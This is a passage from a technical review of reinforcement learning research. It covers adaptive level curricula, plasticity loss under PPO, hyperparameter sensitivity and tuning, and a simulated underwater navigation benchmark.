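Results on a single layout are a poor basis for ranking the methods. On SixteenRoomsFewerDoors, the standard errors range from 0.13 to 0.19, and PATH's lead of 0.26 over PLR is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. PATH's average of 0.87 and standard error of 0.13 would result from four perfect runs and one with a success rate of about 35%. The average over all ten layouts is better evidence for PATH.

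PATH succeeded in these mazes because it started with easy ones and added blocks only after the agent had mastered the previous stage. This is close to a hand-ordered curriculum whose pace depends on the agent's progress. Selection by estimated regret can't explain the success, because PATH never reached its second phase in the 20,000 updates.

Another experiment also suggests that order matters. Liu and Chen replaced some of the harder successors with randomly drawn mazes. After 10,000 updates, the average success rate on the hand-designed layouts was 0.76 with the correct order, 0.67 with 10% random replacements and 0.43 with 50%. Domain randomisation reached 0.18. In this shorter experiment, PATH did enter its second phase, and it scored slightly higher than a version that stayed in the first phase (0.70).

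The advantage was larger in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses ground with gaps, stairs and stumps. The average return over six types of terrain was 67 for domain randomisation, 103 for PLR, 152 for ACCEL and 246 for PATH. PATH moves the robot on as soon as it has mastered a level. Without this rule, PATH's return fell to 217, because the robot kept practising on terrain it could already cross.

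Liu and Chen compared the methods after equal numbers of updates, but the methods needed different amounts of computing time. In MiniGrid, PLR and ACCEL took about 100 hours per run, while domain randomisation and PATH's first phase took about 50. Domain randomisation could therefore have completed about twice as many updates in the time PLR or ACCEL took. This weakens the case for PLR and ACCEL more than the case for PATH.

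Adaptive replay also didn't help in every game. In Leaper, a Procgen game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, agents trained on 300 levels and were tested on 100 new ones. Those trained with domain randomisation solved 57% of the new levels, compared with 45% for PLR, 51% for ACCEL and 66% for PATH. The standard errors are too large to conclude that PLR and ACCEL did worse than random sampling, but nothing here suggests they did better. Liu and Chen suggest that random sampling already covers most of such a small training set.

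### Smaller gains on simulated robots

Weakening a robot's motors changes the physics of its task, unlike adding walls to a maze, and so more closely matches many of the changes a deployed policy might meet. Chang and colleagues tested adaptive curricula on six simulated robots, varying gravity and motor strength by up to 30% in training. For a swimming robot, they varied the thickness of the fluid instead of gravity. They trained the policies with Soft Actor-Critic, so the results don't directly show what would happen with PPO.

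The trained policies then faced three tests. The first reduced motor strength by 22%. The second reduced it by 45% and raised gravity or fluid thickness by 11%. The third kept the 45% reduction and raised gravity or fluid thickness by 33%. The table gives the average score over the six robots, scaled so that 1 is the best average score on the unmodified robot.

| Method | First test | Second test | Third test |
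|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Chang and colleagues describe the first test as slightly beyond the training range, but a reduction of 22% lies within the stated 30%. Inside that range, the choice of levels made almost no difference. In the hardest test, ACCEL scored about a third more than domain randomisation, but still lost more than 60% of the original score. Part of that loss must be unavoidable with such weak motors and high gravity. Training a policy directly under the test conditions would help show how much.

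Chang and colleagues concluded that the gains were smaller than expected. They also found no clear trend in the gravity and motor settings that the algorithms chose during training, even for ACCEL. The algorithms may have failed to find a useful order, or a variation of 30% may offer no natural progression from easy to hard, unlike a maze that starts as an empty room.

### Progress from easy to hard under random sampling

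An agent can move from easy to hard levels even if nobody arranges them in that order. Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, built C-Procgen, a version of Procgen that lets researchers read and set the parameters that control each level. They trained PPO on nine games for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, and drew levels uniformly throughout training.

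In Ninja, the agent jumps between platforms, and longer levels with wider gaps and more bombs are harder. The agent first scored well on easy levels and only much later on hard ones. PPO's average loss per step also shifted from easy levels to harder ones, as would be expected from the learnability score. The critic predicts the outcome fairly well on levels that the agent has mastered or has no hope of completing, so its errors are largest on levels of medium difficulty. The pattern was similar in the other games.

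Uniform sampling of levels still doesn't give each level an equal share of the training data. In Ninja, most of the steps came from hard levels for much of training, while the loss was concentrated on easier ones. Tan and colleagues measure this mismatch by

$$E = \frac{\sum_c q_c\, l_c}{\max_c l_c}$$

where $q_c$ is the share of steps from levels of type $c$ and $l_c$ is the average loss per step on them. If 80% of the steps come from hard levels with a loss of 0.1 and 20% from easy levels with a loss of 0.5, then $E = (0.08 + 0.10)/0.5 = 0.36$. If all the steps came from the easy levels, $E$ would be 1. Games with a lower value tended to benefit more from PLR, which fits the idea that PLR helps by moving practice to more useful levels. With so few games, this correlation is only suggestive.

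Tan and colleagues also removed groups of levels from training. In CoinRun, removing certain levels stopped the agent from progressing to others, so the removed levels had served as stepping stones. In some games, removing other groups improved the overall score, possibly because those levels were too hard to teach the agent much. In Leaper, adding levels between the existing ones helped the agent reach the hardest levels sooner. Adding every possible combination of road and river lanes helped less. These results suggest that including the right intermediate levels may help as much as using an algorithm to reorder the existing ones.

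### Side effects on the network

An adaptive curriculum keeps changing a network's training data, and this can make PPO lose plasticity, as it did in Juliani and Ash's mazes. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks with movable shapes, joints and thrusters. They trained PPO for 2 billion steps, with five seeds per method.

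PLR earned a higher return than domain randomisation, but its critic was worse at ranking situations from bad to good. If three situations lead to returns of 1, 5 and 9, a critic that predicts 2, 3 and 4 has the wrong values but the right order, so its rank correlation is 1. Predicting 3, 2 and 4 would reduce the correlation to 0.5. The network's representations of different situations were also more alike under PLR. Both problems could make learning harder.

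PLR also relies on the critic to choose levels, so the critic's errors can feed back into the training data. In the largest Kinetix tasks, PVL stayed high even though the agent rarely solved the replayed levels. Obando-Ceron and colleagues interpret this as PLR prioritising levels from which the agent could learn little. However, their listed settings give MaxMC as PLR's score, so PVL may not have determined which levels PLR replayed.

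To test whether a healthier network would learn more, they kept PLR's rule unchanged and modified the critic in two ways. Weight clipping limits every weight to a fixed range after each update. HL-Gauss, a form of categorical value prediction, divides the possible returns into 51 intervals and trains the critic to give each interval a probability. The predicted value is the probability-weighted average over the intervals.

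Categorical prediction reduces the influence of extreme errors because the gradient at each of the critic's outputs is the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 in size. With a squared loss, an error of 50 produces a gradient of 100 at the critic's output.

Weight clipping and categorical prediction each improved performance on small and medium tasks. On large tasks, clipping helped substantially and categorical prediction helped modestly, while combining them did about as well as clipping alone. With both changes, the critic ranked situations more accurately and the weights stopped growing. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended training on small tasks to 5 billion steps, standard PLR's return declined, but the modified version kept improving.

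The combination also helped with SFL, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation never adapts its levels, so some of the damage probably comes from long PPO training in general. Adaptive replay may add to the damage or merely coincide with it.

Controlled comparisons by Obando-Ceron and colleagues show that the two changes improve learning under the same curriculum rule, but don't identify the mechanism. The researchers don't claim that adaptive replay damages the network or that growing weights directly reduce performance. Less varied representations aren't always harmful either, since on small and medium tasks the modified networks used fewer independent directions by the end of training but earned more reward. The evidence is also limited to PPO in Kinetix.

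In a final experiment, training moved from small tasks to medium ones and back to small ones. Both versions kept their stored levels and the optimiser's state. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested them throughout on held-out, hand-designed medium tasks. The modified version did better during the first stage and kept its lead during the second. After the return to small tasks, standard PLR lost much of what it had gained on medium ones, while the modified version retained more. Since they tested only medium tasks, the result doesn't show how quickly either version readjusted to small ones, or whether the decline came from forgetting or from a loss of plasticity.

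### When regret cannot fall any further

Even a curriculum that knows the true regret can keep choosing levels that teach the agent nothing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced this problem as regret stagnation. (Obando-Ceron and colleagues credit it to a 2026 paper by Beukman and others.)

The original example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. If it turns left with probability $q$, its regret is $2(1-q)$ in the first maze and $2q$ in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where both values are 1, and training cannot reduce it further.

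Suppose the training set also includes ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret in these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret always chooses the T-mazes. The agent could learn to solve the ordinary mazes without doing any worse in the T-mazes, but it never trains on the ordinary ones.

Beukman and colleagues' solution, ReMiDi, works in stages. It first trains a policy by minimax regret and keeps its behaviour fixed for every sequence of observations that can occur on the levels the teacher chose. It then removes those levels and trains a new policy on the rest. The new policy controls the agent only when the observations couldn't have come from the earlier levels. In the example, the first stage covers the T-mazes and the second trains the agent on the ordinary mazes. Each stage leaves the regret on the earlier levels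 unchanged and can't increase the worst regret on the remaining ones. ReMiDi clearly outperformed standard regret-based methods in tests with high unavoidable regret, but covering every level is impractical for large sets, and Beukman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

Learnability can have the same problem if success on a level depends on chance that the agent can't predict. Suppose every episode of a level draws a hidden current at random, as in the docking example. A vessel without memory succeeds at most 55% of the time, so even after it has learned everything it can, the level's learnability is still $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$, almost the maximum. SFL would keep selecting this level, although the half of its training levels that it picks at random would still include others.

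In Kinetix, low success on frequently replayed levels resembles regret stagnation, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues didn't show that the remaining regret was unavoidable. The network may instead have become too hard to train. Training a newly initialised policy with the same network architecture and observations on only those levels could help to distinguish these explanations. If the new policy learned to solve the levels, their regret was avoidable.

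### New levels and levels that change

Most of these tests measure how well a policy handles a new level that stays fixed during an episode. The walls of a maze don't move, for example, and a robot's motors are equally weak from start to finish. A policy can do well in such tests without having to detect a change. The sequence of small and medium tasks in Kinetix comes closer to testing this, but the network kept learning as the training levels changed, so the results don't show how a frozen policy responds when its environment changes during use.

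Success on fixed levels may not carry over to changing ones. It didn't for most policies with memory in the key-and-door task when the room changed. A curriculum of fixed levels wouldn't teach an agent to discard old information, however well the levels were chosen.

In principle, the algorithms could also train policies for changes during an episode if each level specified a schedule instead of a single setting. For example, a level could have a friction of 1.0 for the first 200 steps and 0.3 afterwards. With ten friction values and one switch after any of the first 999 steps, there would be about 90,000 such levels, compared with ten fixed ones. Random sampling would select each level rarely, so choosing levels based on the agent's results might become more useful. To test this, researchers could train one policy with a curriculum and another with domain randomisation on the same schedules,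 freeze both, and compare their rewards before the switch, just after it and later in the episode.

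## How much does robustness depend on hyperparameters?

Two agents trained with PPO on the same levels can still differ in how well they cope with change, because PPO's results depend heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses and the usual weight updates don't learn. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 24 hyperparameters for PPO, leaving out the size and shape of the networks. Several of these settings govern how fast the policy can change. They affect a frozen policy only through its past training, but for an agent that keeps learning they also determine how quickly it recovers after a change.

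### Clip range

Suppose a change makes an action the best choice in some situation, although the policy takes it there only 1% of the time. If each update multiplies the action's probability by at most $1+\epsilon$, the number of updates $n$ needed to reach a probability of 0.50 satisfies

$$0.01\,(1+\epsilon)^n \ge 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 50}{\ln(1+\epsilon)}$$

| Clip setting $\epsilon$ | Minimum number of updates | Steps, at 4,000 per update |
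|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81 | 324,000 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 168,000 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 88,000 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 60,000 |

Recovery can take longer than this. If the situation comes up 50 times in a batch, there is a 60% chance that the agent never tries the action there, in which case the batch contains no direct evidence for the action.

Real updates can overshoot the clip limit, so the figures in the table are approximate and recovery can also be faster. With two actions, samples of the previously favoured action can lower its probability by 20% per update, from 0.99 to 0.79, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.41. The better action then passes 0.50 after four updates instead of 22.

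A narrow clip does little harm in an environment that never changes if training lasts long enough, but a wide one can stop progress early. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) tried clip settings from 0.01 to 5 on simulated walking tasks in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. Very low values slowed learning, and very high ones made it level off too soon.

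### Learning rate and Adam's averages

If the learning rate is too low, updates end well short of the clip limit and recovery takes longer than the table indicates. If it is too high, noise in each batch keeps disturbing a policy that was already good. Many implementations therefore lower the learning rate to zero over the course of training, which suits a fixed task but not an agent that must keep learning. If the environment changes at step 9 million of a 10-million-step linear schedule, the agent's learning rate is only a tenth of its initial value.

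Adam's two averaging constants also affect recovery. The first, $\beta_1$, controls the average of gradients and is normally set to 0.9. If a steady gradient fell to zero, the weights would still drift by the equivalent of nine more normal steps at this setting, and by 99 with $\beta_1 = 0.99$. A high $\beta_1$ smooths out noise while the environment is stable, but after a change it keeps moving the policy in a direction that may now be wrong.

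This drift, or momentum, can also keep changing the weights after clipping has removed a sample's gradient. Beukman and colleagues found that many passes over each batch could help even with a clip of zero, which in principle allows no change, and they think momentum is a likely reason.

When $\beta_2$ is high, the average of squared gradients adapts slowly, so steps become too large when gradients suddenly grow and too small when they shrink. If gradients become ten times smaller, the standard settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ cut steps to about a tenth of their normal size, and they take about 3,500 updates to recover to half. If $\beta_2$ is also 0.9, steps never fall below about 57% of normal, but the average covers so few gradients that it is noisy, which makes step sizes fluctuate more in a stable environment.

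### Entropy bonus and discount factor

The entropy bonus keeps the policy trying actions that currently look worse. Suppose one of two actions earns 0.1 more than the other and ends the episode either way. With a bonus weight of $\tau$, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus chooses the worse action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1/\tau}}$$

The probability of the worse action is 0.7% for an entropy weight of $\tau = 0.02$ and 12% for $\tau = 0.05$. The larger weight lowers the reward per decision by 0.012, about 18 times as much as the smaller one. But if the two actions then swap values, the newly better action needs at least 8 updates to reach a probability of 0.50 under the larger weight, compared with 24 under the smaller one, with a clip of 0.2. Adaptive Entropy Scheduling adjusts the weight to measured drift, which is meant to avoid a constant reduction in reward. With continuous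 actions, the entropy bonus mainly keeps the policy's standard deviation from shrinking.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the critic has to predict. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If a change halves the reward, the critic's predictions are too high by 5 or 50, respectively. When the critic learns only from the next reward and its own next prediction, each complete refit leaves a fraction $\gamma$ of the error, so halving the error takes 7 refits with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 with $\gamma = 0.99$. PPO usually relies more on recorded rewards. With $\lambda = 0.95$, if the recordings are long, halving the error takes one refit with $\gamma = 0.9$ and four with $\gamma = 0.99$.

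A low discount factor thus makes the critic quicker to correct, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. A reward 50 steps away counts for 61% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ and only 0.5% with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot with the lower discount factor would have little reason to take a long detour around ice, even in an environment it knew perfectly.

### Batch size and parallel environments

A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which actions are good. Four times as much independent data halves the noise. But the agent has to wait longer for each update, and the environment is more likely to change partway through a batch. In an environment that never changes, the main drawback is fewer updates from the same amount of experience. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that larger batches delayed policy collapse in continual training over 15 seeds, and also slowed the build-up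 of dormant units.

Running more copies of a simulator in parallel slows adaptation if friction changes after a fixed total number of steps, because each update uses more of that total and fewer updates fit between changes. If friction instead changes after a fixed number of steps in each copy, adding copies provides more data without delaying adaptation. For example, with 2,048 copies and 256 steps in each, one update uses 524,288 steps. The 22 updates in the clip example would use 11.5 million steps in total, but only 5,632 in each copy. With about a million copies, the total would be 5.9 billion, but each copy would still run for 5,632 steps.

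At 50 actions per second, a single real robot would need almost three hours to collect 524,288 steps for one update, and about 64 hours for 22 updates. Systems with many users can collect data faster. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If a clip of 0.2 limited each update, 22 updates would take 33 to 44 hours.

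### The outer step size

Beukman and colleagues combine several of these settings into one quantity, the outer step size, which is how much the policy changes from one batch to the next. PPO's inner loop takes gradient steps on a recorded batch, and its outer loop collects a new batch with the updated policy. They argue that if the outer step size is too large for the amount of noise in the data, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it.

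They illustrate this with a simple problem, in which noisy gradient descent tries to bring 50 numbers to zero by minimising the sum of their squares. The long-run results for their three step sizes follow from the formula:

| Step size | Steps to halve a large distance | Typical distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.003 | 115 | 0.08 |

The largest step size doesn't increase speed, because it overshoots the target each time, and it settles nine times further from the target than 0.1 does. The smallest step size is the most accurate if the target doesn't move, but it would take almost 40 times as long to follow a target that did.

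The test of this idea on PPO used a task with 512 simulated robots of different shapes. PPO-EWMA, a variant that limits the policy's distance from a running average of its recent weights, controlled the outer step size. The further back the average reaches, the more it restricts changes to the policy. With an average age of 8 gradient steps, performance levelled off early while the policy kept changing a lot. With an age of 4,096, learning was too slow for the available training time. An age of 256 did well.

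They then changed the age during training. Agents that had levelled off at an age of 16 resumed learning immediately when it rose to 256, and eventually did as well as agents that had used 256 from the start. Agents that went from 256 to 16 fell back to the lower level of performance. So a policy that stops improving has not necessarily lost plasticity, since the same network could still learn here once the outer steps were smaller. No learning rate they tried could make up for an age of 8, which suggests that the learning rate and the outer step size have different effects.

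The best outer step size also became smaller as the training budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion steps. A large step size speeds up early progress but leads to lower final performance. For a continuing learner, the relevant budget may be the time between changes rather than its whole lifetime. An agent that encounters a new surface every 100 million steps might do better with a larger outer step size than one that trains on a single surface for 10 billion steps. Beukman and colleagues didn't test this, since they kept the range of tasks fixed.

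### Scaling to a million environments

More parallel environments reduce the noise in each update and tend to make the outer step smaller relative to the amount of data. The designer also has to decide how to divide the larger batch into minibatches. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and taking more gradient steps. If larger minibatches are needed to use the hardware fully, they suggest raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the minibatch size.

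They applied this recipe to Kinetix, the collection of physics tasks, with SFL choosing the training levels. The standard set-up has 2,048 environments and 32 minibatches. They went up to 1,048,576 environments, 512 times as many, on 128 graphics processors. Following the recipe would have required 16,384 minibatches, which the code didn't allow, so they used 1,024 minibatches that were each 16 times as large and multiplied the learning rate by 4.

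The standard version levelled off after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse. The version with a million environments kept improving up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher success rate. On the smallest tasks, 65,536 environments were enough. Without the extra environments, sampling and storing more levels didn't prevent the plateau. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth of its original value did prevent it, but training then took too long to be practical.

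Over a trillion steps, with 268 million steps per batch, the agent changed its data-collecting policy only about 3,700 times, while the standard version does so about 9,500 times in its first five billion steps. However, the larger run made about 12 times as many gradient steps, so the network itself remained trainable for much longer. These final results rest on three seeds, and Beukman and colleagues restrict their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards.

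### How much of a score comes from tuning

Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm relies on separate tuning for each environment. They first rescale scores so that 0 and 1 correspond to the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, and $E$ is the set of environments, the algorithm's sensitivity is

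$$\Phi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best setting for each environment}} - \underbrace{\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best single setting}}$$

For example, suppose a designer tries three settings on two floors:

| Setting | Dry floor | Icy floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

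Tuning for each floor gives an average of 0.95, and the best single setting gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues compared PPO with six variants that rescale its observations, advantages or value targets. They tried five values each for the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy weight and $\lambda$. With each algorithm, they ran all 625 combinations 200 times in each of five simulated robot tasks, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

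No variant clearly raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both the score and sensitivity. The common method, which subtracts the mean of each minibatch and divides by its standard deviation, improved the score more than it increased sensitivity. The other two, which are based on percentiles, increased sensitivity more than they improved the score. Rescaling observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the result was too uncertain to be sure.

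A second measure counts how many hyperparameters a designer has to tune separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some variants gained little after three were tuned, while others kept improving until all four were. Whether plain PPO or one of the percentile methods scored higher depended on how many hyperparameters were tuned.

The exact values depend on the chosen tasks and on the grid, which raises learning rates and entropy weights tenfold at each step. Adkins and colleagues also left out combinations that made training diverge in more than 10% of runs. They still found considerable sensitivity across five fairly similar robot tasks. When they removed any one task, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to PPO.

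### Settings chosen on past conditions

The sensitivity measure assumes that the designer can test every environment before choosing a compromise. In a changing environment, the designer can test only past conditions. If the designer in the example has seen only the dry floor, setting A looks best, but it scores 0.3 on ice. That is 0.6 below the best setting for ice, which is three times the measured sensitivity.

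Research on continuing learners often avoids this problem by running every setting for the agent's whole lifetime and reporting the best one's score over that same lifetime, which is impossible for a deployed system. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the designer test each setting for only the first $k$% of the experiment's $n$ steps. The agent then runs for all $n$ steps with the chosen setting fixed.

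Researchers tested deep Q-learning (DQN) in Catch, where a paddle catches falling objects and two parts of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps. They tuned the hyperparameters on 100,000 steps, 1% of the full 10-million-step experiment. The tuned agents learned well at first, but their performance collapsed after the tuning period. This happened whether the researchers selected settings by average, final or worst-seed performance.

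The agents' settings evidently suited a short run but failed in a long one. Unforeseen conditions need not explain the collapse, since the agents had already gone through ten swaps during tuning and later swaps were of the same kind. DQN also collapsed in a version of CartPole whose rules never changed. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the value selected by tuning on all of it. Short tuning also tended to favour less exploration. Both choices help an agent learn quickly, which is most of what a short test rewards.

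In two other experiments, the tuning period covered less of what came later. In Jelly Bean World, the rewards swapped every 150,000 steps, and tuning used the first 300,000 of 1.5 million steps, which included each version of the rewards once. The tuned DQN agent started better than one with standard settings but did worse over its lifetime. The other experiment used Soft Actor-Critic to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. Settings tuned on the beginning of the walking phase improved early walking, but the robot learned almost nothing about running.

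Another possible cause of that last failure is the tuned agent's small store of experiences. It kept only the latest 10,000, the most the researchers allowed, while the standard version keeps a million. Tuning began after 10,000 steps of random exploration and lasted only another 10,000, which is too short to reveal the benefit of a much larger store.

More tuning generally helped. Mesbahi and colleagues varied the amount of tuning, $k$, across eight values from 1 to 100 in Catch and CartPole, and found that the amount needed for good performance depended on the agent and the task. Remedies for plasticity loss also helped, but none was best everywhere. Pulling weights towards their initial values worked best in Jelly Bean World but worsened performance on the four-legged robot. Layer normalisation did consistently well in CartPole but failed in Jelly Bean World.

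*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, reports that all the algorithms were equally successful when tuned over their whole lifetime. Methods designed for continual learning did better than the others only when tuning was limited. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide differences that matter to someone who has to choose a method in advance.

None of these experiments used PPO. Beukman and colleagues found that longer training calls for smaller outer steps, which suggests that PPO has a similar problem. A short tuning run would favour large steps, even though performance with them levels off later. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for PPO in a changing environment.

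### Shorter tuning and settings that adapt

Later studies have adopted parts of this approach. Coursey and colleagues tuned their continual-learning methods on only the first two tasks of each sequence. They scored each setting by averaging the final reward on the second task with the reward on returning to the first, which penalised settings that caused forgetting. They used only two tasks because a designer won't know all future conditions and because a single training run on the robot-arm tasks took almost a day.

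*The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which uses the online game Agar.io to test continual learning, raises a more basic difficulty. If an agent is supposed to run indefinitely, no particular tuning period is the right one. The paper reused the best settings from a shorter, similar mini-game instead of tuning on the full game of 160 million frames, where standard algorithms then did poorly. By the reasoning of Mesbahi and colleagues, settings from a shorter game may favour fast early learning, so the settings could explain some of the poor performance.

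Another option is to change hyperparameters during training. The robotics settings that Beukman and colleagues took from earlier work adjust the learning rate according to how far the policy moved in the last update. This controls the size of updates but doesn't respond to the environment itself. After an abrupt change, it could lower the learning rate just when the policy needs to move a long way. The experiment that changed the age of PPO-EWMA's average shows that a new outer step size takes effect quickly. However, the researchers chose when to make that change, which an agent would have to do itself.

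Adaptive methods have their own settings, such as the threshold at which the learning rate changes. Adkins and colleagues suggest measuring whether automatically tuning hyperparameters reduces overall sensitivity or only moves it to these new settings.

### Comparisons with unequal tuning

A method can appear better simply because its designers tuned it more. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores under randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A researcher who tries one setting of the old method and 100 settings of the new one, then reports the best score for each, will on average report 100 for the old method and 125 for the new one. Rerunning the best setting with new seeds removes the part of this lead that came from lucky runs, but not the part that came from better settings.

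Beukman and colleagues found a case in robotics where, as with the memory networks, identical settings didn't make the comparison fair. An earlier study introduced SAPG, a method for training with very many parallel environments, and reported a large advantage over PPO. Both methods used minibatches of 98,304 steps. When Beukman and colleagues restored the simulator's usual size of 16,384 and changed nothing else, both methods improved and the gap between them narrowed.

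Simon and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by giving every method the same tuning budget. To save time, they stopped a trial after its second evaluation, at about 2 million steps, if it was doing worse than the median of earlier trials. This is reasonable for a fixed task, but it favours settings that lead to fast early learning over those that start slowly and reach higher final performance. In a changing environment, giving each method the same number of trials would be fair only if all the trials also covered the same early conditions and the later conditions were held back for the final test.

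## How well does PPO do in simulated moving water?

A vehicle in moving water has to correct for a current that it may not be able to measure, and a small error can make it hit a rock. In *Aquatic Navigation*, Corsi, Camponogara and Farinelli (2024) built a benchmark for this problem and trained PPO agents to navigate caves with currents, using a curriculum and a smaller clip setting. The agents learned to reach the goal but still hit the walls sometimes. The experiments don't establish how much each part of the training helped.

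### The simulated caves

Corsi and colleagues built their simulator in Unity, a video game engine, with a plug-in that models water as moving particles. The designer can adjust properties such as the water's viscosity and the particles' speed. Corsi and colleagues tried various settings until the water suited their research goals, and they do not describe comparing it with measurements of real currents.

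In the main task, an underwater vehicle has to navigate without a map to the far end of a cave. At each step it observes 31 numbers, 28 of them from distance sensors covering the 180 degrees in front of it. That leaves three for the direction of the target and the vehicle's linear and angular velocity. Linear velocity in three dimensions would take three numbers by itself, so the policy can't observe the vehicle's full motion. It also doesn't observe the current. Its discrete actions move the vehicle forwards, turn it or change its depth.

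### A reward that barely penalises collisions

Corsi and colleagues first tried a sparse reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −1 for running out of time. The vehicle never learned to reach the goal. They then gave it a reward at every step. Reaching the goal earned 500, and every other step earned

$$r_t = 10\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.01 - 0.01\,c_t$$

where $d_t$ is the remaining distance to the goal and $c_t$ is 1 if the vehicle hits something and 0 otherwise. A series of invisible panels along the tunnel measures the distance around its bends, because the straight-line distance could reward the vehicle for heading into a wall. The vehicle moves slowly enough that the progress term stays between −0.03 and 0.03.

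A collision therefore lowers the reward only as much as one extra time step does, apart from any progress the vehicle loses. A hundred collisions would lower the total by 1, while reaching the goal adds 500, so two policies could earn almost the same reward even if one hit the walls far more often.

A second version of the reward adds a penalty for being close to walls. Each of the 28 sensors adds more to the penalty as the nearest obstacle in its direction gets closer, and the total can reach 0.6 per step. If every sensor detected a wall at half its range, the penalty would be 0.3, ten times the largest possible reward for progress. This gives the vehicle a strong incentive to stay away from walls, but it also heavily penalises every step in a narrow passage.

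### Three stages of training

The curriculum moved the vehicle through three caves:

| Training steps | Shape of the cave | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 million | Wide, with gentle turns | None |
| 1.5 to 2.5 million | Narrow passages between wider areas | Half strength |
| After 2.5 million | A long series of curves | Full strength |

Corsi and colleagues also lowered the clip setting from 0.2 to 0.1 over the course of the curriculum, to protect the basic movement skills learned in the first cave. They lowered the learning rate in the last stage for a similar reason. They didn't freeze any layers, so all the network's weights could keep adapting. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the whole task for the same total number of steps.

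Each set of experiments used ten seeds. The curriculum agents' reward dropped at each change of cave and quickly recovered. Both groups ended with a reward of about 1,200, and the curriculum agents reached that level slightly sooner. Corsi and colleagues report that the smaller clip setting clearly improved learning, though they show this only in a chart.

The score of 1,200 is hard to interpret. With the published constants, an episode earns 500 at the goal and at most 0.02 on any other step, after the time penalty. An episode would need at least 35,000 steps to earn 1,200, and fewer than 30 such episodes would fit into the million steps of the middle stage. The reported score may use a different scale or combine several episodes. It can't be converted into a success rate, and the best possible score is unknown.

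### Collisions in unseen caves

The more important result for reliability is that the curriculum agents had fewer collisions in caves they hadn't trained in. This is compatible with the equal rewards, since collisions hardly affect the reward. But the evidence is thin. The collision counts appear only in a chart, and the text of the appendix that Corsi and colleagues refer to for details discusses only the effect of the penalty for being close to walls. In the hardest test cave, this penalty reduced collisions and increased the average distance from the walls, but didn't eliminate unsafe behaviour.

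The final test used a model of part of Porth yr Ogof, a cave in South Wales that often floods when the nearby river overflows. Corsi and colleagues built the model from a three-dimensional scan and tested a policy trained with the curriculum, the step-by-step reward and the wall penalty. The vehicle started from random positions and had to find its way out, and any collision counted as failure.

Corsi and colleagues give the success rate only in a chart. They write that the vehicle could explore the whole cave without catastrophic collisions, but that closer analysis found limits to its safety and generalisation in particular situations. Some starting positions must be closer to the exit than others, so the average success rate probably overstates how often the vehicle could travel the full length of the cave.

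Counting a trip as a failure if it has any collision is a much stricter test than counting collisions. If collisions occur independently, a vehicle that averages three per trip will complete about 5% of its trips without one. Reducing the average to one raises this to only 37%, and reaching 90% requires an average of about 0.1. A policy can therefore greatly reduce collisions and still fail most of its trips.

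Corsi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a surface vehicle that had to avoid rocks and reefs on a new random map in each episode. They considered this task simpler, but PPO still had difficulty finding an optimal policy, especially on safety.

### What could explain the safer behaviour

The order of the caves may not fully explain the lower number of collisions, because the curriculum also changed the clip setting and the learning rate. Both changes make the policy move less between batches, and Beukman and colleagues found that this alone can improve the final policy.

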